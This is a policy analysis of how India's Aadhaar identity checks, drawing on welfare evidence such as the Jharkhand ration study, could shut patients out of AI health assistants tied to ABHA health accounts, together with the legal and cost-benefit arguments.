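# What India's Aadhaar failures teach about AI health assistants that require a national ID

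## How a national ID can stand between a patient and an AI health assistant

Aadhaar is India's 12-digit national identity number. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government body that issues it, stores each holder's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph with it. An AI health assistant is software that uses a language model to answer a person's health questions or advise them on what to do. Since 2021, India has built a system of digital health accounts, which people normally open with their Aadhaar number, and in 2026 the government began adding AI to the apps that run on those accounts. In February 2026, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla proposed going further and giving every Indian an AI doctor through Aadhaar.

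Many Indians must already pass an Aadhaar check to get food rations, nutrition supplements and maternity payments, and eligible people have lost benefits because of these checks. An experiment in the state of Jharkhand found that checks at ration shops cut off some households that were entitled to food, and more recently mothers have had to pass a face match to collect take-home rations. An AI health assistant that requires the same login could fail the same people. This inference from welfare programmes is fairly strong for the login itself, which would use the same number, phone and fingerprint, but weaker for everything that happens after it.

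### What an Aadhaar check involves

When a service needs to know that a person is the holder of a given Aadhaar number, it sends UIDAI the number together with some proof, and UIDAI compares the proof with what it has on file. This is authentication. The proof can take four main forms:

- **One-time password (OTP).** UIDAI texts a code to the mobile number on the person's Aadhaar record. Example: a man opens a health account at home by typing in the code that has just arrived on his phone.
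- **Fingerprint.** Example: a widow presses her thumb to a scanner before the ration dealer weighs out her rice.
- **Iris.** Example: a mason whose fingertips have worn smooth looks into an iris camera instead.
- **Face.** Example: a nutrition worker photographs a young mother with a phone, and software compares the picture with the mother's Aadhaar photograph.

The health ministry also accepts a "demographic" match, in which the typed name, date of birth and gender agree with the record. This check is much weaker because anyone who knows a woman's name and date of birth can pass it.

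A fingerprint, iris or face check can reject the right person (a false non-match) or accept the wrong one (a false match). A one-time password (OTP) involves no biometric matching, but it proves only that someone has a particular phone. If the ID holder gave up the linked SIM card years ago, the code goes to a stranger or to nobody.

Two other operations are common in the Indian system. Seeding links an Aadhaar number to another record, as when a ration office enters each family member's number beside their name on a ration card. A clerk can get this wrong with nobody else in the room, and the family finds out later at the counter. The other operation, e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), is an authentication that also passes the holder's details to the service, as when a hospital's insurance desk scans a patient's finger and receives her name and address. According to *Create ABHA Number*,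 a consent form from Tata Memorial Centre, a public cancer hospital, UIDAI returns either the e-KYC details or just a "Yes" after a successful check.

### The health account

The Ayushman Bharat Health Account, or ABHA, is a separate 14-digit number that identifies a patient to hospitals, laboratories, pharmacies and insurers. It is part of the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, which the government launched in September 2021 to connect the country's medical records. The National Health Authority, which runs the mission, stores only demographic details centrally, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Ayushman Bharat Health Accounts* (2024), a written answer to parliament. Medical records stay with the hospital or laboratory that made them, and other providers can fetch them once the patient consents.

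GConnect's *ABDM* reproduces an early official list of questions and answers that gives a legal reason for creating a separate health number. The government could make Aadhaar compulsory only for direct transfers of welfare benefits. Its use for any other purpose had to be voluntary, so health needed its own identifier. During the pilot, people could link the new number to a mobile phone without using Aadhaar.

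In practice the ABHA and Aadhaar numbers have become closely linked. By November 2024 the ministry listed two documents people could use to open an ABHA, Aadhaar and the driving licence, and Aadhaar is much the easier route. An applicant who uses Aadhaar gets the account at once. One who uses a licence, according to the developer documentation in *ABHA Number Creation via Driving Licence*, must verify a mobile number, type in her details and upload pictures of both sides of the licence. She then receives only an enrolment number and has to visit a health facility, where a worker compares the photograph with her face. A government poster, Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission's *Create ABHA in 1 minute*, promotes only the Aadhaar route and offers biometrics to people who have no mobile number on their Aadhaar record. It also says that users can log in to the ABHA app afterwards with a code sent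 by text or email, or with a password. So a patient may face the Aadhaar check only once, when she opens the account, and after that she needs to receive a code or remember her password.

India had 147 million digital health ID accounts at the end of 2021 and 722 million at the end of 2024, according to ministry figures in Biometric Update's *India's digital health ID system surpasses 900 million accounts*. The last official count, which the Press Information Bureau gave for 12 August 2026, was 964.3 million accounts and over 1.1 billion linked records. For September, IANS's *India shifts from hospital‑centric care to integrated healthcare ecosystem* (2026) relayed a newspaper's figures of over 978 million accounts and over 1.21 billion records, or about 1.2 records per account. Some patients surely have a dozen records, so a great many accounts must be empty or nearly empty. An assistant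 that relies on these accounts for a patient's history will often find none.

Opening an ABHA is voluntary, as the ministry has told parliament. But nearly 130 million of the accounts that existed in November 2024, about a fifth, came through CoWIN, the covid vaccination portal. They belonged to people who had shown Aadhaar as their ID at the vaccination site, and the ministry said that the vaccinator had obtained their consent. It is hard to know how much people understood while queuing for a vaccination. On the government's blood-bank portal, eRaktKosh, the consent text includes a line in which a member of staff confirms having explained the terms to the patient.

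The pressure to create an ABHA has since grown. Biometric Update reported that in March 2026 the medical-education regulator directed all medical colleges to create one for everyone who comes for treatment, including in emergencies. In September the central government was pushing for "saturation", according to Hindustan Times' *Centre push for wider adoption of ABHA accounts* (2026). Even when the account is legally voluntary, patients may find it hard to refuse at a hospital desk.

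The officials who promote ABHA can point to a real benefit. ABHA holders can scan a QR code at a hospital entrance to get a place in the outpatient queue. The Press Information Bureau's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026) cites a study that found this cut the wait from about an hour to between two and five minutes. *India Hits 25 Cr OPD Registrations via ABHA Scan Service* (2026) reports that patients had registered this way 250 million times, at 30,800 facilities, by August 2026.

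Aadhaar itself is compulsory in one large health programme. The Pradhan Mantri Jan Arogya Yojana (PM-JAY) is a public insurance scheme that covers 120 million poorer families for up to 500,000 rupees of hospital care a year. According to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Use of Aadhaar for Health Schemes* (2024), members must go through e-KYC to join and authenticate again whenever they use the scheme. The ministry promised other means of identification to members who have no Aadhaar number, but it did not mention members who have a number and fail the check.

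### What exists and what is still a proposal

Khosla, founder of the American investment firm Khosla Ventures, proposed at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that AI give every Indian round-the-clock primary care at almost no cost, along with help for chronic disease, mental health therapy, physiotherapy and nutrition coaching. A non-profit company would build and run the systems, then transfer them into the Aadhaar ecosystem with a service layer modelled on UPI, India's instant payment network, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Tutors, Doctors And Farm Experts For All*. In the Khosla Ventures essay *AI, an enabler of universal access, increased equity, and global influence*, he describes a "personal Aadhaar AI portal" and estimates that the medical side would cost a billion dollars a month, less than a dollar per Indian.

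Khosla's plan is meant to provide medical advice, but he did not specify, in the talk or the essay, what a patient would have to do to log in. He treated identity as a solved problem, "where the hard work has already been done", a premise that Aadhaar's record in welfare puts in doubt. He also wanted the services to help "the bottom half of the population" most, and these are largely the people who depend on rations and have had identity checks fail before.

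The essay is more careful than the headlines. Khosla calls for trials that compare AI with human services, and for doctors to keep oversight until researchers have tested AI alone exhaustively. He lists weak phones, missing languages, consent and privacy among the obstacles, but doesn't mention people who cannot get through the identity check. He also suggests that a portal tied to identity could help domestic security and reduce terrorism. Some patients would want to know about that use before typing in a health question.

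The nearest system in operation is Aarogya Setu 2.0. The original Aarogya Setu, the government's covid contact-tracing app, had nearly 200 million downloads (Onmanorama, 2026). Health minister J. P. Nadda relaunched it on 29 June 2026 as an app for personal health records. A user uploads a laboratory report as a PDF or photograph. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, then works with Google's Medical Data Toolkit to identify the document type and extract the test names, methods and results. According to *NHA integrates Google AI into Aarogya Setu 2.0 for digital health records* (Rajput, 2026), the toolkit applies fixed rules to put these into a standard format that different hospitals' computers can exchange. The rules keep the format consistent but would not necessarily catch a decimal point that the model had misread.

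Whether the app gives medical advice depends on where one draws the line. Reading a report is clerical work, but the Press Information Bureau also lists "AI-driven health insights", which combine the user's uploads with the records linked to her ABHA to show trends in general wellness and in biomarkers (measurements such as blood sugar). Nothing described there is a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. But a patient who sees her blood sugar rising on a chart may well change what she eats or takes, and in that case the chart has served as advice.

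The bureau presents opening an ABHA as a feature of the app, not a condition of using it, though only people who have one can see linked records. Booking a doctor involves another identity check. The app books through the Unified Health Interface, an open network that lets patients on one app find providers on another, and a gateway run by the National Health Authority authenticates patients by their ABHA credentials. The network's five live services include doctor consultations and ambulance booking. If the gateway also applies the ABHA check to ambulance requests, a failed check would delay the request by minutes, which may be too long for the patient.

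Any AI health assistant that joined this network would have to follow its identity rules and pass a security audit of how it handles and protects patient data. An app could pass that audit and still shut out everyone with an outdated phone number.

On the same day, Nadda launched a second service, a WhatsApp chatbot for PM-JAY members called Ayushman Sarathi. According to Prokerala's *JP Nadda launches Ayushman Sarathi WhatsApp Chatbot, unified Drug Registry* (2026), members can use it to check whether they qualify and to register a complaint. They can also apply for their insurance card, download it or lock it. None of this is medical advice. Much of the menu consists of identity steps, including "Re-do eKYC" and "Link Aadhaar", which is seeding done from the member's own phone. These steps could help a member who has found an error in her record, if she can complete them.

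The announcements since June have mostly concerned records and administration. A feature list that Andaman Sheekha published in September again lists digitised documents, teleconsultation and AI-based insights. Business Today's *Ayushman Bharat gets an AI makeover* (2026) reports that in November the government had proposals to automate insurance claims, digitise medical records and monitor the insurance scheme with AI. Remote medical advice is already widely available, but from human doctors. IANS reported that the national telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, passed 500 million consultations on 15 September.

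### One patient's path

Meena, an invented patient, is 28 and seven months pregnant, and lives in a village in Bihar. For two days she has had a bad headache and blurred vision, which in late pregnancy can be signs of dangerously high blood pressure. She turns to an AI doctor of the kind Khosla has in mind, also invented, which requires an ABHA login and can read the records linked to the account.

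A woman with a valid Aadhaar number and an urgent health question may be unable to get an answer from an AI health assistant. Her household has one smartphone, and her husband has taken it to work. When he brings it home, she opens the app and finds that she needs an ABHA health account. She enters her Aadhaar number, and UIDAI texts a code to the phone number on her Aadhaar record, but her father threw away that SIM card before she married. She can still create the account with her fingerprint, but only at a facility with a reader, and the reader may reject her finger. She can't sign up with a driving licence because she doesn't have one.

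Suppose instead that Meena's husband already has an account on the phone. The Hitavada's *Nadda launches Aarogya Setu 2.0 application* (2026) reported that Aarogya Setu 2.0 lets a user manage family members' health profiles under a single account, and it is reasonable to expect an assistant to do the same. If Meena taps her mother-in-law's profile by mistake, she is mistaken for her mother-in-law even though no check has failed, because the login confirms only that someone is holding the husband's phone.

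The assistant can now give Meena bad advice. Her mother-in-law's record lists a prescription for enalapril, a common tablet for high blood pressure that can seriously harm a foetus. The assistant tells Meena to keep taking her usual tablets, so she borrows some. The right profile would have prevented this, but it would not have guaranteed a good answer. If Meena's own record is empty, as so many must be, the assistant learns that she is pregnant only if she mentions it or if it asks. Otherwise it may treat the problem as an ordinary headache and suggest rest.

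Even if the assistant works and tells the patient to get to a hospital today, she may need her ABHA to book the ambulance. If her family relies on PM-JAY to pay, she must also authenticate with Aadhaar when she arrives, perhaps with the same finger that the fingerprint reader rejected before. An assistant that asked for no ID would remove the earlier obstacles but not this one, so she might still be unable to act on its advice.

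### Exclusion errors and inclusion errors

Welfare researchers sort such failures into two kinds. An exclusion error occurs when a programme refuses or loses an eligible person. An inclusion error occurs when it serves an ineligible person or somebody diverts the benefit.

When Meena can't register because her code went to a dead SIM card, that is an exclusion error. The operator may see only an unfinished registration if she gives up, or nothing at all if she never had the phone. An exclusion error that doesn't appear in the system's own figures is called a silent exclusion.

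Inclusion errors are harder to locate on Meena's path. A ration scheme has a list of entitled households, so a dealer can serve someone who is not on it. But anyone is eligible to ask a general health question, such as why her head hurts, so an identity check has hardly anyone to keep out. Inclusion errors become possible once the assistant opens something that belongs to one person, such as a medical record or an insurance balance. When Meena opened her mother-in-law's profile, the assistant made an inclusion error by giving her another woman's private history. It also answered Meena without using her own history, so she lost something she was entitled to.

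The advice about the tablets fits neither definition, and here the comparison with welfare no longer holds. A ration is a fixed good that a dealer hands over every month, so a researcher can measure how much of it a household didn't receive. An assistant can withhold advice, but it can also give wrong advice to a patient who logged in successfully. Studies of ration shops can help predict who will fail to log in, but they are almost no help in judging the answers given to people who succeed.

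## Deciding whether the assistant needs to know who is asking

A login can improve a medical answer only by giving the assistant facts about the patient. Many questions can be answered without such facts, and for others the patient can type them in herself. An app usually has several functions, so the operator has to decide for each one whether users must identify themselves.

| What the patient wants | Example | What the assistant has to know | Reason to ask who she is |
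|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Which foods contain iron? | Nothing | Hardly any |
| Emergency warning signs | Headache and blurred vision in late pregnancy | Symptoms, age, pregnancy, rough location | To call her back or send help |
| Advice based on records | Is my blood sugar getting worse? | That she may see this record | The record is private, and the wrong one would mislead |
| Prescription | More blood pressure tablets | Name, age, medical history | A doctor answers for the medicine |
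| Insurance | Will the scheme pay for my operation? | That she belongs to an insured family | The cover belongs to that family |

The Medical Council of India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020), which govern how doctors treat patients remotely, distinguish health education from counselling. Health education covers general messages about diet, smoking, exercise or infections, while counselling is specific advice to one patient, such as food restrictions for someone on anticancer drugs. To counsel a patient, an assistant needs the name of the drug she takes, but she can provide that without proving who she is.

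In an emergency, when the assistant asks for identification matters more than how much it asks for. Under the guidelines, a doctor in a first consultation confirms who the patient is, then quickly checks whether she needs emergency care. Confirming identity takes a few seconds on a phone call because the doctor only has to ask for a name and an age. If an assistant kept this order but required an Aadhaar code instead of a spoken name, Meena would never get to mention her blurred vision. The assistant should ask about danger signs first and leave any login until afterwards.

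A login is hard to avoid when an assistant needs a patient's records, because the operator has to keep strangers out of her file. But a patient can often supply the record herself. Aarogya Setu 2.0 already reads laboratory reports that users upload, and an assistant could answer a question about an uploaded report without fetching anything from a health account.

A prescription depends on what the doctor knows about the patient. Under the guidelines, a doctor can recommend paracetamol by any means of communication, but must use video to prescribe some medicines on a first consultation. Enalapril, the tablet Meena borrowed, is one of the medicines a doctor may renew remotely for somebody who already takes it. The doctor must ask the patient's age before prescribing anything, and ask for proof if there is doubt. A child can consult only alongside an adult, whose identity the doctor must establish.

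Anyone should be able to ask whether PM-JAY pays for dialysis, but only a member should be able to see or lock a family's card. Most of the services on the Ayushman Sarathi menu, including the card for people over 70 that Prokerala lists, are also for members only, so an identity check there makes sense. Aarogya Setu 2.0 has a more mixed menu, with insurance information, health records and a tool for finding nearby health facilities, according to IANS's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission links over 104 crore health records* (2026). A single login for the whole app would require the same proof of identity from a woman looking for the nearest hospital as from one opening her medical file.

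### The case for asking

The simplest reason for an assistant to know who is asking is continuity. An assistant that remembers last month's conversation can notice that a cough has lasted five weeks. An account can also give it access to hospital records that show things the patient has forgotten or never understood, such as an old allergy. And if the operator discovers that the assistant has been giving a wrong dose, it can warn the people who received it, provided it knows how to reach them. Doctors already have to keep teleconsultation records for three years, or ten in medico-legal cases, according to the Telemedicine Society of India's *Telehealth Newsletter* (2026).

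None of this requires a national ID. A phone number or an account with a password would be enough for the reminder about the cough and the warning about the dose. Aadhaar has a real advantage only for fetching existing records, because the health accounts that connect them mostly depend on it.

An assistant that required Aadhaar from every user would be stricter than the telemedicine guidelines are for a doctor prescribing medicine over WhatsApp. Under the guidelines, doctor and patient must know each other's identity, but the doctor may confirm the patient's by name, age, address, email, phone number, registered ID or any other means that seems appropriate. At a follow-up, a message from the patient's registered phone number is normally enough. The guidelines allow audio and text consultations while acknowledging that impostors are more likely on audio calls and that neither side can be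 sure who the other is in a text chat. A family member may also consult on the patient's behalf, for instance when the patient is present or has given formal authorisation.

Doctors may still prefer strong ID. According to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a guide by the Indian law firm JSA, a doctor who misidentifies a patient can face disciplinary proceedings and, at worst, lose their registration. A platform that employs doctors therefore has a motive to check identity more strictly than necessary, which harms patients who can't pass.

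The guidelines' rule on AI is much more restrictive than the rule on identity. AI-based platforms may not counsel patients or prescribe to them. They may help a doctor evaluate a patient, but the doctor has to deliver the counselling or prescription directly. The AI rule is in a chapter on platforms that connect patients with doctors, so the operator of a stand-alone assistant could argue that it doesn't apply. The wording is broad, though, and an AI doctor like the one Khosla proposes would probably need new rules.

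The Telemedicine Society reported in March 2026 that it expected new guidelines to replace the 2020 telemedicine guidelines, and that a committee would add more on the role of AI. In June, Chambers still listed the 2020 guidelines as in force and found no statute specific to AI. It described the government's February health AI strategy as a policy direction. An operator planning a service now can't be sure which functions it will be allowed to offer, which is one more reason not to build the login into all of them.

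An AI tool on eSanjeevani, India's national telemedicine service, already works without a patient login, and the doctor identifies the patient. Chambers reports that the tool assisted doctors in more than 282 million consultations between April 2023 and November 2025.

### People who stay away

Some patients who could pass an identity check will not take it, because they don't want their name attached to their question. The Indian evidence on this comes from HIV treatment, where the government supplies free antiretroviral drugs that patients must take daily for life.

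The National AIDS Control Organisation wanted Aadhaar in the programme to stop patients from registering at several centres, The Hindu reported. A Rajasthan official said the computer would "blink" when a person had already registered elsewhere. In Karnataka, according to Deccan Herald, officials also thought the number would help them trace patients who had stopped treatment, while activists expected it to make more patients stop.

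Patients' accounts mostly support the activists. Quartz reported that treatment centres in several states were asking for Aadhaar numbers. The national organisation called this voluntary, but patient groups said centres pressed hard for the number and sometimes withheld treatment until they got it. Geeta Moorthy, an outreach worker in Secunderabad, had seen seven patients leave the programme in a year. Privacy International's *HIV Positive people dropping out of treatment programmes* dates these reports to November 2017 and says patients left because they feared that linking Aadhaar to their treatment would expose their HIV status. It also mentions reports that some of those who left had died.

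Parash, a 27-year-old man who spoke to Gulf Times, had collected his drugs from a charity by showing his driving licence or voter card. A government hospital in Delhi turned him away because he had no Aadhaar, although he also had a passport.

These are individual cases, and nobody compared centres that asked for Aadhaar with similar ones that did not. Deccan Herald reported that more than 50,000 patients in Karnataka, about 16% of those affected, had dropped out of treatment since 2004. Most of them must have left for other reasons, since the count starts years before India issued its first Aadhaar number. The reports therefore show that fear of the link drove some people out of treatment, but not how often this happened.

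The most persuasive evidence is a decision by health officials in Mumbai. In January 2020, the city's AIDS control society began registering patients by fingerprint in its own system, starting at three centres, after some people refused to link their treatment to Aadhaar, according to Biometric Update's *Mumbai introduces biometric attendance system for HIV patients*. A senior health official said patients feared disclosure and stigma. The city wanted to make sure patients kept to their treatment, and decided it could do that without the national number.

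It is uncertain how far this carries over to an AI assistant. People on HIV treatment have a strong reason to accept the link, because the drugs keep them alive. People who are only considering an HIV test give up much less by closing the app, so a login might deter a larger share of them. But typing a question may feel safer than handing an identity number to a clerk. Abortion and mental health raise the same fear of exposure, though the reports about Aadhaar concern only HIV. In May 2026 the Telemedicine Society of India reported that India's national mental health institute had issued guidelines for mental health apps that cover transparency and data privacy.

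The threat may also come from someone at home. If a woman asks about ending a pregnancy through an account on her husband's phone, the verification code arrives on his phone and the conversation may stay in an app that he opens every day. Promises about encryption and consent won't help her. Those promises are also incomplete, since most health organisations have until May 2027 to comply with the core of India's data protection law, according to Chambers.

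People who stay away never fail a check, so the operator's error figures don't include them. Any estimate of the harm done by requiring a login has to include this silent exclusion.

### Why the argument from grain fails for advice

Governments justify strict checks in welfare mainly as a defence against fraud. Suppose that is the only reason for a login. Let *e* be the share of legitimate users it shuts out, including those who stay away, and *L* the loss to each of them. Let *f* be the share of illegitimate uses it prevents, and *C* the cost of each such use. The login pays when

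*f* × *C* > *e* × *L*

This form of the rule assumes one illegitimate use for every legitimate user. If there is only one for every ten legitimate users, the left side is a tenth as large. Except where stated, the numbers below are invented and only show how the comparison works.

Suppose a household of five is entitled to 25 kilograms of rice a month, which resells at 30 rupees a kilogram. A thief who draws the ration gets 750 rupees' worth, so *C* is 750. A poor family that misses its rice loses more than the market price, because it may go hungry or borrow, so let *L* be 1,500. Assume there is one fraudulent claim for every ten honest households, and a fingerprint check stops half of these claims. The check can stop an impostor but not a dealer who gives short weight. It saves 0.5 × 750 ÷ 10, or 37.5 rupees, per honest household. If it shuts out 2% of honest households, the loss is 30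 rupees per honest household, slightly less than the saving. At 5%, the loss is 75 rupees, twice the saving. A reasonable official could therefore support or oppose the check, depending on the exclusion rate.

For health advice, Khosla's estimate of a billion dollars a month for the whole population comes to roughly 60 rupees per person. If each person has ten conversations a month, *C* is 6 rupees. Hardly anyone is ineligible to ask a health question, but assume again that there is one illegitimate user, perhaps a company reselling the answers, for every ten legitimate ones, and that the login stops 90% of illegitimate users. The login then saves 0.9 × 6 ÷ 10, or about half a rupee, per legitimate conversation. If it blocks 2% of those conversations, it is worthwhile only if the average blocked patient loses less than 27 rupees, about the price of a short bus ride.

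More abuse would not justify the login. If half of all traffic were illegitimate, the break-even loss would rise to 270 rupees. But if one blocked conversation in a thousand concerned an emergency that the patient then missed, at a cost of 500,000 rupees (the yearly hospital cover of a PM-JAY family), those cases alone would bring the average loss per blocked conversation to 500 rupees. An operator could also stop most bulk misuse by limiting how many questions one device may ask, so only the abuse that such a limit misses should count toward the login's benefit.

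Somebody who steals rice can sell it, but advice costs almost nothing to produce and has little resale value. Good advice can still be worth as much as food to the rightful recipient. But being locked out of an assistant that misses warning signs may be no loss at all, and *L* can even be negative.

The comparison can also go against an ID check in insurance, where fraud is expensive. If a hospital stay is worth as much to an honest patient as it costs the scheme when an impostor gets it, *L* and *C* cancel out, and only the numbers of honest patients refused and false claims stopped matter. Suppose there is one false claim per hundred members, and the check stops half of the false claims but also fails 2% of honest members. Then about four honest patients lose their cover for each false claim stopped. The scheme has to know whose cover to charge, so it can't drop identity altogether, but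 it needs another way to verify patients who fail the check.

Records add a benefit that has nothing to do with fraud. Let *R* be the gain from better-informed answers, averaged over all legitimate users. The login now pays when

*f* × *C* + *R* > *e* × *L*

This gain could be large for a diabetic with years of test results, but it is zero for the many people whose accounts are empty. The formula also overstates the case for a compulsory login, because an operator can get much of *R* from an optional one. Suppose 60 of 100 patients would log in by choice. If the login is compulsory, 90 log in and the other 10 fail or stay away. If three in ten of the 30 extra people have a useful record, 9 patients get a better answer and 10 get no answer. Those 9 would have had an answer anyway, so compulsion does more good than harm only if the improvement is worth more to each of them than a whole answer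 is to someone else. That could happen if the record shows a dangerous drug interaction, but the assistant can also ask all users what medicines they take and whether they are pregnant.

### Whether anyone is worse off

Defenders of a login can reply that *L* is zero, because a person who can't log in is no worse off than before the assistant existed. This is a fair point about a small pilot. It would be wrong to forbid a service that helps 95 people because it fails to reach five, especially if the alternative is no service at all.

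The argument depends on other health services staying the same. Khosla argues to the government that AI can deliver care at a fraction of the cost of today's services and that India could never train enough doctors. Although he wants doctors to keep oversight for now, a finance ministry that accepted his case might stop filling posts at rural clinics, and then Meena would have neither the nurse nor the assistant. So far eSanjeevani, at least, is still growing. As long as a patient who fails the login can reach one of its doctors, her loss is limited. An operator who relies on this argument should check each year that patients can still reach those doctors.

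An AI assistant can change how people use clinics even if budgets stay the same. In its April 2026 newsletter, the Telemedicine Society of India described AI as the new "front door" of healthcare, with fewer visits for minor complaints. If clinics come to expect that patients have already consulted an assistant, those who couldn't use one will arrive less prepared. When taxes pay for a service, "no worse off than before" is a weak standard, because people left out can reasonably compare themselves with neighbours who have access.

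Free consumer chatbots reduce both the harm and the benefit of requiring a government login. Someone who fails the login can ask a chatbot instead, provided she has a phone and can write in a language it handles well, so she loses less than it first appears. But the login also prevents almost no fraud, because people who can get free advice anywhere have no reason to cheat their way into the official service. The login mainly sorts people between services. Those with a stigmatised question or an outdated phone number go to a commercial product that may know nothing about Indian clinics, while the official service, perhaps better tested, keeps the patients who were easiest to reach.

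### When the law lets Aadhaar be compulsory

Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016 allows the central or a state government to require Aadhaar for publicly funded subsidies, benefits and services. The government must offer other means of identification to people who have not yet received a number. Like the ministry's promise to PM-JAY members, this safeguard doesn't mention people who have a number but fail the check.

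In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld section 7 by four votes to one. The majority held that "benefits" and "services" covered only welfare aimed at deprived groups, so education authorities could not make Aadhaar a condition of school admission or examinations. It also asked for other ways to prove identity for people whose fingerprints fail with age, illness or hard labour. The judgment struck down the part of section 57 that had let private companies demand Aadhaar under a contract.

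On this reading, a state could probably require Aadhaar for an assistant that served only PM-JAY members, because the scheme is targeted welfare. The requirement would be much harder to justify for an AI doctor open to every Indian, which would serve the rich as well as the poor. The government could ask Parliament for a specific law, since amendments passed in 2019 allow mandatory authentication where an Act of Parliament requires it. Otherwise, a service that uses authentication must tell people about other ways to identify themselves, and can't turn away anyone who refuses the check or can't complete it.

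On 31 January 2025, the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) opened authentication to private entities and named health services among the beneficiaries. The Hitavada's *Government amends Aadhaar Act* (2025) reported that a company needs government approval for its proposal, though the headline is misleading because the ministry changed rules made under the Act. A lawyers' account on Mondaq describes the amendment as a process by which private entities may authenticate people for the purposes in the rules. This allows companies to offer the check, but the underlying rules, from 2020, make authentication for these purposes voluntary. A start-up with approval could therefore put an Aadhaar button on its login page but would also have to provide another way in.

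On 30 April 2025, in *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, Justices Pardiwala and Mahadevan of the Supreme Court ruled on digital checks that some people can't complete (Supreme Court of India, *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors*, 2025, record of proceedings). The lead petitioner, an acid attack survivor, could not blink for the camera when a bank tried to verify her. The Court declared a fundamental right to inclusive and meaningful digital access, according to The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (2025). Simte (2025) notes in *Access Denied?* that the designers of these checks had not taken disabled users into account. The Court's directions included an accessible alternative for completing the check, audio descriptions, sign language interpretation and voice-enabled services (Verdictum, *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible*).

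The judges directed these orders at government and regulators, mostly to benefit disabled people. A health assistant that required users to blink or turn their heads, with no alternative, would be hard to defend after this judgment. A man whose only problem is that he lost his SIM card in 2019 has a weaker claim under these orders and would do better to rely on the 2019 amendments.

Legal scholars Kishwar and Goyal (2026) want courts to go further. In *Automating Exclusion*, they argue that face recognition for nutrition benefits should be optional, and that the state should create offline ways to claim benefits and legal remedies before it enforces the check. Their argument rests on the right to food that a 2013 Act gives mothers and children. No Indian statute gives anyone a right to an AI health assistant, so a patient would have to argue from the constitutional right to life, which the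 Supreme Court has long held to include health.

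## Estimating who the login will shut out

To use an AI health assistant through Aadhaar, a person needs an Aadhaar number, a link between that number and the service (in practice an ABHA health account), the phone whose number is on her Aadhaar record, a signal, and a successful identity check. If any one of these is missing, she gets no answer. So an operator who knows that nearly every adult in a district has an Aadhaar number still doesn't know how many of them can log in.

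Suppose each step stops 5% of the people who reach it. Of 1,000 people, 950 have a number, about 900 of those also have an account, 857 have the right phone too, 815 have a signal, and 774 pass the check. The login shuts out 226 people, more than a fifth, although the loss at each step is small.

This assumes that somebody who fails at one step is no more likely than anyone else to fail at the others, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 are poor, old or far from a town, and that each step would stop 17% of them but only 2% of the other 800. The average loss per step is still 5%, but the login now shuts out 121 of the 200 and 77 of the 800. The total is a little lower, at 198, but a fifth of the people make up three-fifths of those shut out. Their exclusion is also harder to fix. The phone step would stop 34 of the 200, but if the operator solved that problem completely,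 only 16 of the 34 would get in, because the other 18 would fail at another step.

The causes of login failure tend to occur together. People's Archive of Rural India described Dhari Ram, a 67-year-old former stone-breaker in the hill state of Uttarakhand. His pension of 1,000 rupees a month stopped in October 2016, after the state ended payments to people who had not submitted their Aadhaar details. The office where he had to register was about 65 kilometres from his village. He had a hernia and couldn't afford surgery at a hospital 150 kilometres away. Free medical advice could help him a lot, but his age, former trade, poverty and address all make a login more likely to fail.

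### Jharkhand requires a fingerprint

The best measurement of what a compulsory ID check does comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) studied what happened when the state began to require Aadhaar fingerprints at ration shops, which sell grain to eligible families at 80 to 90% below the market price. The full monthly ration saved the average family about 595 rupees, equal to 14% of the rural poverty-line income.

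The state agreed to introduce the machines in random order across 132 sub-districts, which average 96,000 people each. The rollout began in 87 of them in August 2016. The other 45 waited until the following April and May, so they served as a comparison group without the check. The researchers followed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries, chosen to represent 15.1 million people. They interviewed the panel once before the change and three times afterwards, and compared the answers with official records of what each shop had received. In early 2017, 91% of households in the first 87 sub-districts said their shop was using the check, compared with 6% in the other 45.

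The dealer typed in the ration card number, and the machine listed the family members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. The member collecting the rations then put a finger on the scanner. After three failed scans, she could ask for a code by text message, but this was little help in a state with 40 phone connections for every 100 rural people. If no one in the family had a linked number, the machine listed no names, and the dealer had no effective way to override it.

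The government saved no money, households received as much food as before on average, and about a fifth of the food's value still went missing between the government and the families. But the average cost of collecting the ration, in time and fares, rose 17%, from 41 to 48 rupees a month. Wasted trips doubled, from about one every eight months per household to one every four. Families could also no longer send whoever had time, because the person collecting the ration needed a fingerprint the machine would accept.

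Some households also lost their entire ration, which the average does not show. The chance that a household received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, which would mean nearly 300,000 people across the 17 districts the sample represents. That estimate is only borderline statistically significant. The evidence is much stronger for the 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their card before the rollout, whose chance of getting nothing rose by 10 points. Since 23% of 10 points is 2.3 points, these households account for nearly all of the average rise. They lost 49 rupees' worth of food a month, about an eighth of what similar households received in areas without the check. They were also poorer and less educated.

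The check may also have failed some households that did have a linked number. The estimated rise for them was 2.3 points, with a margin of error from no harm to about 5 points. Their cost of collecting food also rose significantly, by about 9 rupees a month, so the check was a nuisance even to people who got their rice.

### What carries over to a health assistant

The best-established harm in Jharkhand fell on people whose ration cards had no linked Aadhaar number, which shut them out before they reached the fingerprint scanner. For a health assistant, the nearest equivalent to that link is an ABHA account. India has about 964 million ABHA accounts and more than 1.4 billion people, so roughly a third of the population has no account. Jharkhand was in a slightly better position when it started its rollout, with about three-quarters of ration cards linked.

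The 10-point figure probably understates the effect on people who never get an account. It describes households that had no link in May 2016, and most of these had one by October, when only 5.5% of cards in the first group of areas remained unlinked. The few households that stayed unlinked must have done far worse than the average for all those unlinked in May. An assistant that requires an account would shut out everyone who lacks one, not just one in ten.

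Counting by household would also lead an operator to underestimate how many people the login will shut out. In Jharkhand, the average family had 4.4 members but only 2.4 linked numbers on its card, so nearly half of the people entitled to food couldn't have collected it themselves. This did limited damage at ration shops, because one member can collect rice for everyone. But a health record belongs to one person, so each family member would need her own link.

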